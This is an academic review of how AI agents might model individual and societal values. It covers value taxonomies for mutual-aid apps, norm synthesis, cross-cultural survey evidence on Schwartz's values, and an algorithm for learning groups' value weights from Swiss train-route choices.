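A better reason is that we can compare the weights people give a value only if it means the same thing to each of them. Suppose Marta gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and Tomas gives it 0.1. If she means an even split of the work and he means getting back what he puts in, we can't conclude that she cares about fairness more. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues therefore treat a shared meaning as necessary for interpreting and comparing people's value systems, and separate models of individuals do not supply one. They assume that the society already has such a meaning, and give medicine as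 an example, but the need for a shared meaning doesn't show that one exists. A designer could also impose a definition that members of the society wouldn't recognise.

### People other than the user

An agent may act for one person, but its actions affect others. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, therefore describe ethics as "inherently a multiagent concern". In one of their examples, an agent decides how loudly a phone should ring. If Tomas's mother calls while he is in a library, a loud ring may serve his safety or hers, but it disturbs everyone reading nearby. An agent with a perfect model of Tomas could still get this wrong if he doesn't care about the other readers. Murukannaiah and colleagues want the agent to consider the values of everyone its action affects. Their stakeholders include people who make no decisions within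 a system, such as a patient whom doctors and nurses are transferring.

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) make a similar case using city planning, where developers, residents and advocacy groups want different things from the same land. They conclude that aligning a single agent is not enough, and that designers should think in terms of many agents that reason about one another's values and negotiate.

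This is a sound objection to an agent that serves only its user, but Harsanyi wanted to count everyone's preferences, and Russell's principles also cover people in general. Murukannaiah and colleagues propose modelling the value preferences of each affected person, so their argument mainly supports modelling many individuals. A social model becomes more useful when the agent is among strangers. Tomas's phone has no information about the forty people in the library and no way to collect their preferences before it rings, so it has to rely on generalisations about what people in libraries expect and how much they mind noise.

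### Rules that bind everyone

The expectation of quiet in a library is a norm. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that values belong to individual agents, whereas norms apply to a whole society of agents. Marta's group needs one rule about asking for help, even if each member would prefer a different one. Agents that help choose such rules, or decide when to break them, need a way to judge a rule that covers everybody.

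Models of individuals are not enough when a group must make a single decision, because someone also has to decide how the members' values count towards it. But the group could do this by voting or averaging, which use only the members' separate values. The argument therefore supports adding a collective level to individual models, and it does not show whether the society has values of its own that such a model would miss.

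### Moving between communities

The best argument comes from Osman and d'Inverno's two mutual-aid communities, which understand fairness differently. The developers of uHelp, an app for such groups, first discussed fairness with an association of single parents in Barcelona. The parents chose balanced give and take, to stop members from constantly asking for help and never offering any. The organisers of the later community wanted its older members to feel free to ask for help without volunteering, so they sought an even split of the work among the volunteers.

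An agent that had perfectly learned one parent's view would start refusing the older members' requests as soon as it moved to the second community. More data about that parent's choices at home wouldn't help. Balanced give and take requires other people, and whether someone asks for too much depends on her arrangement with her neighbours. If Marta belonged to both communities, she could follow both communities' definitions without changing her mind. This is a reason to model communities as well as the people in them.

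Montes and colleagues describe how the concrete meaning of gender equality changes within the same community. At work it means equal pay and career advancement for equal work, while at home it means an even division of domestic tasks. This kind of variation is a weaker reason to model whole societies, because the agent sometimes needs to know what people are doing rather than which society they belong to.

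It is also unclear which society a designer should model. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) arranges values in three nested levels: universal, national and industry, and organisational. The higher levels constrain the lower ones. Marta's street belongs to a city and a country, but an agent that learned fairness from national surveys might have no information about the street's rota.

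### Turning fairness into something a program can check

Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that runs from general ideas to specific ones. In the uHelp example, "fairness" is at the top, with "reciprocity" and "fair treatment" below it. Reciprocity leads to balanced give and take, and fair treatment leads to a balanced division of labour and fitting rewards for harder tasks. At the bottom are properties that a program can check, such as whether a member's requests are in proportion to their offers of help. These properties ground the value by giving it a concrete meaning that a program can use to score options in one domain. Some ideas have no grounding yet. For example, nobody has specified how uHelp should measure a fitting reward.

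Experience can show that a property is poorly chosen. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app first compares the number of requests a member makes with the number of times other members have chosen that member to help. A willing volunteer whom nobody chooses would then be unable to ask for anything. The designers can correct this by counting offers to help instead.

Each idea and property can also have an importance, which in the example runs from −1 for something people oppose to 1 for something of the utmost importance. Few people would want to supply all these numbers, so an algorithm calculates many of them. It sets a general idea's importance to the average importance of the more specific ideas directly below it. If the ideas directly below fairness are reciprocity, with an importance of 0.8, and fair treatment, with 0.4, fairness must have 0.6. If someone has already given fairness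 0.9, the program reports an error.

Communities can share a taxonomy of values but weight those values differently. Osman and d'Inverno suppose that the single parents see the newer idea of fairness, like it, and decide they want both.

| Property | Single parents, after revision | Community supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in proportion to offers of help | 0.8 | 0 |
| Requests in proportion to times chosen to help | 0 | 0 |
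| Work divided evenly among volunteers | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A community can therefore redefine fairness by changing its weights. This complicates the claim that people agree on what values mean but rank them differently. Suppose Tomas cares only about balanced requests and Marta cares only about dividing the work evenly. We could say that they mean different things by "fairness", or that they share a taxonomy and rank its branches differently. A designer who chooses the second description will find more agreement about meaning, although Tomas and Marta disagree just as much under either description.

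A taxonomy always belongs to some person or group. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) say in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, a shorter account of the model, that there is no universal taxonomy for fairness. A group's taxonomy describes the group as a whole, and individual members may not share it. The model also has a notation for one party's beliefs about another's values. An agent could use this notation to record what it believes a group values, separately from the values it acts on.

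Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should arrive at its taxonomy. They mention that the users of an app might vote, a hospital might leave the decision to an elected board of medical staff, or a company might decide for the robot it makes. These options give very different people the authority to decide. If the company decides, the robot's taxonomy belongs to a collective that may not include the people who live with the robot.

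To judge how well some behaviour fits a value, the model checks how far the behaviour satisfies each property, multiplies each result by the property's importance, and averages the products. In the example, balanced requests have an importance of 1 and the community half satisfies them, while an even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and the community satisfies it to a degree of 0.9:

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

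The properties in this example concern outcomes, but designers can also write properties about acts themselves, such as a ban on lying.

The scoring is flawed because the formula divides by the number of properties, so the score can fall even when nothing has got worse. If the community adds a third property with an importance of 0.1 and satisfies it completely, the score falls to 0.35. Dividing by the properties' total importance would fix this when all the weights are positive, and the score in this example would then rise slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66.

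The property for balanced give and take contains a more revealing slip. It is described as meaning that members should not ask for more help than they offer, but its formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be *greater* than 1, so a member who asks ten times and offers five times satisfies it. Osman and d'Inverno give the same formula in the shorter account. The error is easy to correct, but an app that used the formula would reward the greed the single parents wanted to prevent. The parents could agree to the words "balanced give and take" without seeing the formula an engineer wrote for them.

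### Choosing norms by their results

Value engineering, as Montes and colleagues propose it, uses groundings to judge the rules that govern agents. A person gives each agent goals that express a value in a particular context. The agent can meet these goals to different degrees, and the importance of the value determines how fully it must meet them. For example, an agent might measure economic equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. The more important equality is to the agent, the lower the index must be for the agent to accept it.

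The agents then work out or simulate what would happen under a proposed norm. If the outcome meets the goal well, the norm is aligned with the value. Values also give the agents a reason to accept the norm. Because the agents may have different goals, Montes and colleagues suggest that they choose norms together by voting, argument or negotiation. They propose this as a research direction and report no experiments with it.

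Sierra and colleagues had already given a way to calculate how well a norm aligns with a value. They model the world as a set of states connected by actions, and a norm changes where some actions lead. For example, under a 20% income tax, a person keeps only 80% of their salary. The researchers measure alignment by averaging how much each step in the possible sequences of events under the norm improves or worsens the world with respect to the value.

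In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) have a central designer choose the norms instead of the agents, and they score only the final state. They illustrate the method with a simulated society of 200 agents who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of the agents always try to evade tax. The norms set tax rates for five wealth groups, each group's share of the common fund, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. A search algorithm tries many combinations of these settings and recombines the most successful ones.

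The equality score is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Wealth is initially distributed uniformly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about one third, so the society starts with an equality score of about 0.33. The fairness score is twice the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of the population, minus 1. If six of the ten evaders are in the poorest fifth, the fairness score is 0.2.

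The equality score is a natural use of a standard measure. The fairness score is odd because it is highest when every evader is among the poorest, however little tax they evaded. It also ignores how the norms treat the other 190 agents. Montes and Sierra offer the example only as an illustration, and they say that the designer has complete control over what the values mean. Their method finds norms that serve a definition of fairness, but it provides no evidence that any society holds that definition.

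In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar start from a list of candidate norms and a society's ranking of its values. At an airport, for example, the choice between checking every passport and letting people through depends on how the society ranks safety and free movement. One method scores each norm by how well it serves the society's values, then picks the compatible set of norms with the highest total. However, several "mediocre" norms can then outweigh a much more important one. If a norm that protects safety scores 10 and is incompatible with three minor norms that score 4 each, the method picks the minor norms by 12 to 10.

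Serramia and colleagues therefore prefer a non-numerical method, which ranks norms by how highly the society ranks the values they promote, and then ranks sets of norms in a similar way. This stops a large number of minor norms from outranking an important one. But if the method records only whether a norm promotes a value, then in a society that ranks safety highest, a norm that does very little for safety could outrank three that do a great deal for every other value. Serramia and colleagues also allow more detailed labels, which would reduce this problem.

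Both methods take the society's ranking as given. The University of Barcelona (2022) similarly defines a value system as the moral values that members of a society share and the preferences among them. This suggests one ranking for everybody, although the university's researchers also study how to combine different value systems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think a single ranking can misrepresent a diverse society. So people who agree that designers should model a society's values can still disagree about whether the model should represent Marta and Tomas separately.

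### Asking the people affected

Value-sensitive design is an approach to technology that learns what values mean, and how they rank, from the people a system will affect. Tzeng and Dignum note that these people include indirect as well as direct stakeholders. Designers identify the stakeholders and what they value, often in workshops. They also study how people use the technology and test whether it respects those values, and they repeat the process when new concerns emerge. Osman and d'Inverno want to add programs that check a system's alignment while it runs.

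On Marta's street, the designers of a scheduling agent would have to talk to the new family as well as the group's established members. The members all think newcomers should wait a year before asking for help, so designers who surveyed only members would find no disagreement, even if the new family objected.

Osman and d'Inverno follow some value-sensitive designers in refusing to fix one universal list of values. They accept that there is evidence that all humans share some values, such as those Schwartz describes. But new technologies give rise to new values, and different communities care about different things. They report that firefighters in Costa Rica had quite different values from firefighters in Catalonia. At the Barcelona hospital where they worked, doctors began with the four standard values of medical ethics, then added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

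A defender of universal lists could reply that pain control is a specific form of doing good or avoiding harm. Tzeng and Dignum take a middle position, treating Schwartz's list as a good starting point but too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, two people appeal to the same value, but one defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, while the other opposes it because pollution harms the community. Even if everyone accepted one list, designers would still have to find out what its values mean in each place, so the dispute over the list matters less than it seems.

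Asking people about their values also has limits. Osman and d'Inverno found that doctors were ready to name and rank values, but think that expecting this of every app user would be too demanding. They suggest that an AI system could learn a taxonomy of values from past interactions and let people approve or correct it. Murukannaiah and colleagues are more doubtful about direct questions, and cite evidence that people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas do not predict what they do. They would rather observe how people act and whether others approve.

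Observation alone could mislead an agent in the community that supports older people. It would see that some members ask for help every week and never offer any, and that volunteers keep turning up. The volunteers might think this is fair, or they might be too polite to complain.

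## How far members of a society share their values

An agent can model a society's values only if its members have enough in common. Premise 3 of the argument is that people largely agree on what their values mean but rank them differently, often depending on their group. Psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence about rankings, mostly by comparing countries, but much less about meanings.

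### Schwartz's circle of ten values

Most research on value rankings uses Schwartz's theory. Schwartz reasoned that people everywhere have to satisfy their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. They turn these requirements into goals they can talk about, and he sorted the goals into ten basic values.

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so a promotion may bring someone both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour openness to change, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Universalism and benevolence, which concern other people's welfare, lie opposite power and achievement. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism, and between tradition and hedonism, as nearly universal.

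The circle predicts how people's answers will vary together. For example, people who rate power unusually highly should also tend to rate achievement highly and universalism low. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, tested the theory on 97 samples from 44 countries, and researchers have since found a very similar structure in more than 80 countries. People in most countries therefore seem to experience the same values as conflicting, though they could still disagree about which should take priority.

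The original questionnaire lists 56 or 57 items, such as "honesty" and "wealth", each with a short explanation. People rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to their principles) through 0 (unimportant) to 7 (of supreme importance). A person's score for benevolence is the average of their ratings for the benevolence items. In a later questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and say how much each one resembles them, which is easier for anyone unused to rating abstract words.

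### A ranking that many countries share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average value ratings across countries. They used 13 roughly representative samples of adults from a country or region, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54. The table gives the average rank of each value, with 1 as the most important. Values in adjacent rows are also adjacent in the circle, as are security and power.

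| Basic value | Examples from the questionnaire | National samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Wealth, social power | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Achievement | Success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | A varied life, daring | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
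| Benevolence | Helpfulness, honesty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tradition | Respect for tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Conformity | Obedience, self-discipline | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Security | Family security | 4 | 4 | 5 |

To see whether individual countries follow this order, Schwartz and Bardi compared each country's ten averages with those of the other countries in the same set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

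They tentatively suggest that societies teach the values they need in order to function. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, so benevolence comes first. Universalism comes slightly lower because people need it mainly when they deal with outsiders. This is plausible, but the ranking could fit the needs of societies without being caused by them.

African teachers and students are the main exception. Their countries' mean correlations with the general pattern were 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. In every black African sample, the average person rated conformity above all other values and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Yet the African countries resembled one another closely, with mean correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first.

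The national samples give little evidence of how far this exception extends, because the only African sample consisted of employed white people in a South African town. Its correlation of 0.97 was the highest of the 13 samples.

Relying on teachers and students may also exaggerate agreement elsewhere. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, compared more and less educated people within 95 countries, using survey answers from 268,992 people. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They found that highly educated people's beliefs, values and behaviour were closer to those of Western countries. A London School of Economics summary, *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), reports that educated people were significantly closer to the United States in 70% of the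 countries. Education is unlikely to explain all of Schwartz and Bardi's result, because the 13 national samples produced almost the same ranking, but those samples cover far fewer countries.

### Disagreement behind the averages

Two countries can have the same average value ratings even if people disagree more in one than in the other. Suppose everyone on one street rates benevolence 5 and conformity 4. On another street, half the residents rate them 7 and 1, and the other half rate them 3 and 7. The averages are still 5 and 4, but half the people on the second street put conformity first. Schwartz and Bardi's correlations would not differ between the two streets.

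Fischer and Schwartz (*Whence differences in value priorities?*, 2011) looked at individuals as well as averages. They used the original questionnaire with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the portrait questionnaire with 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines people's values.

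*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports Fischer and Schwartz's finding that a person's country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variance in individuals' values. Even at 12%, the typical difference between two people from the same country is √0.88, or about 94%, of the typical difference between two people drawn from all the countries together, because variance is based on squared differences. An agent could therefore infer very little from Tomas's country about how highly he ranks achievement.

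These percentages probably understate the influence of countries somewhat. People answer questionnaires a little carelessly, and the resulting errors count as differences between individuals but largely cancel out in a country's average. If a third of the variance were such error, removing it would raise a country share of 12% to 18%, which would still leave most of the variation within countries.

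Conformity was again unusual. Fischer and Schwartz found that it was the only value whose pattern made it a good candidate for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. This is rather awkward for modelling a nation's values, because it suggests that people's views on obedience and self-restraint reflect their country more than their views on equality or freedom do.

### Whether a value means the same thing to everyone

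Two people can give a value the same importance but apply it to different things. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey they tended to support it slightly less.

Hanel and colleagues studied which behaviour people associate with values by asking 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and Wales to describe situations in which particular values mattered. Each person wrote about four of the study's 23 values. Some answers differed greatly between countries. When asked about protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians.

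But people within each country also gave very different answers. Across all 23 values, only seven examples in Brazil and seven in Britain came from at least half the respondents to a question. None did in India, where the students answered in English and their replies were often hard to interpret. Hanel and colleagues suggest that answers varied because people treat values as truisms and rarely discuss them, so they have little occasion to work out a common understanding.

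The researchers then showed 677 students in Brazil and Britain examples, such as saving water, and asked which of six values each one promoted most. They counted an example as correctly matched if students chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer. Brazilian students correctly matched 94 of 138 examples and British students 110 of 137, with 86 matched in both countries. The two groups disagreed very strongly about only five examples. For instance, 84% of the Brazilian students connected "living your own life and not following the crowd" with self-discipline, while 83% of the British students connected it with freedom. Schwartz's theory places those two values on opposite sides of the circle.

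The open-ended questions probably understate agreement, since someone who doesn't think of recycling may still accept that it protects the environment. The matching task probably overstates it, because the researchers chose the alternative answers at random and some were easy to rule out. Students would easily see, for example, that keeping a secret has more to do with loyalty than with wealth.

People do not choose between two understandings of a value in either task. Members of both mutual-aid communities that Osman and d'Inverno describe could recognise balanced give and take and an even division of work as examples of fairness, but they would still want different rules. People in different countries therefore seem to share a rough idea of what many values mean, but people in the same country may not agree on the more exact meaning that a program needs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues'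 assumption that a society already agrees on a value's meaning is safer for a hospital with written standards than for a whole nation.

### Whether countries are growing apart

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and morality. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions that appeared in every wave of the survey. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and measured how widely the averages varied.

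The spread increased for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and obedience, rising 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

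Most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, and it has slowed. Among 33 countries with data for each decade from the 1990s to the 2010s, values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change after that. Countries near one another have become more alike in their values. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which rose in some and fell in others.

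This is compatible with the common ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found. Many of the questions that showed the most divergence concern particular practices, such as divorce and abortion, and an opinion about divorce is closer to an attitude than to a value. People in two countries could give freedom the same importance and disagree about whether it includes the freedom to leave a marriage. A designer would miss this disagreement by looking only at basic values, and might exaggerate how much the underlying values differ by looking only at opinions about divorce.

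An earlier study, *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, reached a more mixed conclusion. It compared about 28,000 people surveyed in 18 countries between 1995 and 1998 with about 30,000 surveyed in the same countries between 2010 and 2014. It reports a general shift towards traits typical of rich Western countries, and convergence in the qualities parents want in their children. The years covered may explain part of the disagreement, since they leave out the 1980s and include much of the period in which divergence slowed. Jackson and Medvedev's evidence is a better guide to the whole period because it is broader and their result held when they looked only at countries that had taken part in several waves.

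Talhelm (2026) argues in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that as people become richer, they can do more of what they already value, so societies with different values grow further apart. His evidence about countries comes from Jackson and Medvedev, but he adds a comparison of Chinese provinces. Provinces with a history of rice farming, which required neighbours to cooperate over irrigation, score higher on an index of collectivism based on household census data. Between 1982 and 2020, as China became much richer, the correlation between rice farming and the index rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Mainland China has only 31 provinces and equivalent regions, so an increase of that size could be due to chance. The index also measures how people live, such as whether three generations share a home, rather than what they value.

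### How quickly a model would go out of date

*Cultural churn* is how much a country's answers to the World Values Survey change from one wave to the next. *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* scores 71 countries on an index adapted from a measure of genetic difference between populations. A score of 0 means no change. Canada averages 0.004, the United States 0.014 and Egypt 0.075.

The scores are rough. Each country's score depends on which questions its survey included, although an alternative index using only 45 regular questions gives very similar results. Ten countries have data only for the 1990s interval, when scores were highest, which could make them look less stable than they are. A country's pace of change can also vary a great deal from one interval to the next. India's score rose from 0.015 to 0.100.

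Countries' positions relative to one another are more stable. The World Values Survey maps societies by how secular they are and how much they value individual autonomy, and reports that their positions have changed remarkably little since the early 1980s. *Do cultures change?* quotes research by Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Chris Welzel to the same effect, and concludes that such scores are suitable only for comparing countries. An agent on Marta's street needs to know what her neighbours think now, and knowing that they are still more permissive than people somewhere else would not help it much. A designer would have to update the agent's model more often in a fast-changing country, and should probably not rely on a ten-year-old survey in any country.

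### What the questionnaires can and cannot measure

All these comparisons assume that the questions work the same way in every language. Schwartz and Bardi used 39 language versions, which translators checked by back-translation, translating each version back into the original language to see whether the meaning had survived. Within each of 47 cultures, 45 of the items related to one another in nearly the same way, so Schwartz and Bardi treat their meanings as nearly equivalent. This is good evidence that people understand "honesty" and "loyalty" as related ideas, but weaker evidence that a rating of 6 means the same in Finnish as in Japanese, since a translated word can sound stronger or more old-fashioned than the original.

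Some people also rate everything highly. Researchers correct for this by adjusting each sample's average to the same level, but they cannot recover a ranking from someone who gives every item a 6. *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* uses identical answers as one sign of careless responding, because many values conflict in Schwartz's theory, so a sincere person is unlikely to rate them all the same. Its measure of survey quality was higher in richer countries. Schwartz and Bardi found that answers in six of the teacher and student samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, did not clearly distinguish several of the ten values. They think this partly explains why those samples fit the common ranking poorly, though they regard the emphasis on conformity as real.

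The list of values seems reasonably complete for one this general. Schwartz and Bardi report that researchers in 18 countries each added up to six values they thought were missing, and every addition fitted one of the ten types. This supports Tzeng and Dignum's view that the list is a good starting point.

### What people say and what they do

People may also say that they value kindness because it sounds good. Schwartz and Bardi respond by citing studies from around 20 countries in which people's ratings were related in the predicted ways to how they voted, which medical specialty they chose, whether they cooperated and how they treated the environment. They do not report how strong these relationships were. They also mention evidence from Finland and Israel that people who tend to present themselves flatteringly are no more likely than others to rate values as important.

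This evidence shows that ratings can help to distinguish one person from another, but not that people act on their values in the order in which they rank them. Suppose Marta rates helpfulness 7 and spends three hours a month helping neighbours, while Tomas rates it 5 and spends one hour. Their ratings predict who helps more, but both might rate success much lower than helpfulness and still spend forty hours a week pursuing it. The common ranking, with benevolence first and power last, is therefore better evidence of what people approve of than of how they live.

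Some of the gap is due to attention. Hanel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who thought about a typical example of a value were afterwards more likely to act on it than people who thought about an unusual one. This fits Oyserman's view that values affect judgment mainly when something brings them to mind. The differences in people's examples therefore have some practical importance, since someone who cares a great deal about the environment may not insulate their loft if they never connect home insulation with the environment.

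Murukannaiah and colleagues prefer to learn values from conduct instead, but this also has a drawback, because people often fall short of values they sincerely hold. Someone who values honesty but occasionally lies to avoid an argument would probably not want an agent to conclude that honesty matters less to her than avoiding arguments.

### Nations, professions and streets

For most basic values, a nation is a poor unit to model, because people within it differ almost as much as people in general. National data are more useful for questions on which countries have moved apart, such as divorce or obedience, and for first guesses about strangers. Even then, a single national model can misrepresent large groups. According to the LSE summary, less educated Russians were culturally very distant from Americans, but Russians with a degree were much closer.

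Values also vary with age and occupation. Schwartz and Bardi found significant differences between teachers and students on eight of the ten values. Teachers gave more importance to security, tradition and conformity, and students gave more to stimulation and hedonism. The two groups' overall ratings were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.93. Grouping people by profession is therefore not necessarily better than grouping them by country, and researchers should check whether a profession's members agree before using their average. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) did this with business professionals, identifying the dimensions of Schwartz's survey on which professionals in the same society agreed.

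There is a better case for modelling the group that has to live with a particular decision, such as the members of a mutual-aid group or the staff and patients of a hospital ward. Such a group needs a common rule, so it has a reason to work out what fairness or respect will mean in practice. This argument doesn't rely on surveys showing that small groups agree more about their values. Designers can use national surveys to decide what to ask, and then ask the group's members.

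The social position could also be wrong about this. Researchers could test it by asking people in many communities to judge new cases, and then predicting each person's judgments from a few of her earlier ones. If adding her neighbours' or colleagues' judgments did not improve the predictions, the empirical case for social models would be very weak, and designers could model individuals. If judgments from people anywhere in the world improved the predictions just as much, one universal model would be enough.

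Country explains only 2% to 12% of the variance in broad value priorities, which is already fairly close to this second result. But none of these studies measured how much the exact meaning of a value varies between communities in the same country. The single parents in Barcelona and the volunteers who help older people suggest that it may vary a great deal, though two communities are limited evidence.

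## How a society's value system can be defined and learned from choices

To calculate with values such as fairness, an agent needs a score for each option on each value, a measure of how much people care about each value, and a way to tell which people resemble one another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combined these elements into one definition in July 2025 and wrote an algorithm that estimates them from people's choices. Their findings bear on premise 6 of the argument, that designers can represent a society's value systems well enough for agents to act on the result.

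### Shared scores and different weights

Suppose that people choosing between train routes care about three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. The definition begins with a grounding, which scores every route on each value, and it assumes that everyone in the society shares these scores. A person's value system is then a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The total for a route *r* is the weighted sum of its scores:

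total(*r*) = *w*₁*A*₁(*r*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*r*) + *w*₃*A*₃(*r*)

Here *A*₁(*r*) is the route's score on the first value, and *w*₁ is the weight of that value. Marta is usually in a hurry, so her weights are 0.7 for time, 0.1 for cost and 0.2 for comfort. Tomas would rather save money, so his weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Route | Time | Cost | Comfort | Marta's total | Tomas's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
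| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Marta takes X and Tomas takes Y, although they agree that X is faster and Y is cheaper.

A society's value system consists of the shared grounding, a list of weightings, and an assignment of each person to one weighting. The list can range from a single weighting for everyone to a separate one for each person.

### Measuring how well the model fits

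*Coherence* measures how well the grounding captures what people mean by the values. Researchers can show people pairs of routes and ask which one is, for example, more comfortable. Let *e*ᵢⱼ be the share of person *j*'s comparisons on value *i* that the grounding gets wrong. For *N* people and *m* values:

coherence = 1 − (1/*mN*) Σ *e*ᵢⱼ

*Representativeness* measures how well the weightings match what people choose overall. If *d*ⱼ is the share of person *j*'s choices that her assigned weighting gets wrong, then:

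representativeness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ *d*ⱼ

*Conciseness* measures how much the weightings differ from one another. For any two of them, *k* and *l*, let *D*(*k*, *l*) be the share of pairs that they rank differently, averaged over people. Conciseness is the smallest of these shares:

conciseness = min *D*(*k*, *l*)

A conciseness of 0 means at least two weightings rank every pair the same way, so one of them is redundant. The measure is undefined for a society with only one weighting.

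Suppose Marta and Tomas make four choices each. Marta's weights match all four of her choices, and Tomas's match three of his. Representativeness is 1 − (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.875. If their weightings differ on three of the eight pairs, conciseness is 0.375.

Adding a group usually raises representativeness and lowers conciseness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues balance the two by dividing conciseness by 1 minus representativeness. This ratio is a version of the Dunn index, a standard clustering measure. They admit that it is an obvious choice and still needs experimental support. For Marta and Tomas, the ratio is 0.375/0.125, or 3.

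### Learning the scores and the groups together

The learning problem has two levels. The first requires the grounding to be as coherent as possible. At the second, the algorithm considers only groundings that meet this requirement and looks for the weights, number of groups and assignment of people to groups that give the highest index.

Settling the grounding before learning the weights can fail, as a counterexample from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows. We can restate it with trains. Route A is the fastest and least comfortable, B is the slowest and most comfortable, and C is in between on both. A traveller likes A best, then B, then C. Suppose A scores 1 for speed and 0 for comfort, and B scores the reverse. If C scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the traveller's order. But if C scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7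 for comfort, no weights produce that order, because preferring A to B requires a larger weight on speed than on comfort, and preferring B to C requires the opposite.

Both sets of scores are consistent with everything the traveller said about which routes are faster and more comfortable, so the algorithm has to use her choices to decide between them. This is sensible, but it means that people's preferences influence the scores that are supposed to express what a value means.

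The algorithm alternates between sorting people into groups and improving its model of each group:

1. It starts with a neural network for each value, which scores the options, and a set of weights for each possible group.
2. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match her choices.
3. It then adjusts the networks and weights to make people's actual choices more probable, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn differences in score into probabilities. It also pushes the two most similar groups apart. A penalty for errors in the value scores grows for as long as coherence is below the best level reached so far.
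4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Because this procedure can get stuck on a mediocre solution, the algorithm keeps several solutions in memory. It picks one to improve, favouring the better ones, and sometimes alters it at random first by adding or removing a group and changing some of the numbers.

### The Swiss train study

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,492 choices by 388 people in Switzerland. Each person chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The dataset's documentation, *apollo_swissRouteChoiceData*, describes the source as a stated choice survey, so people said which route they would take but did not have to buy a ticket. The average route took about 53 minutes and cost about 20 Swiss francs, according to a data dictionary from Apollo, a software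 package for modelling choices.

With one weighting for everybody, the model matched 80.7% of choices on average over ten runs. Guessing would match about half. With two weightings it matched 81.5%, and with three it matched 84.5%. The table shows the average results for three groups.

| Main value | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
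| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

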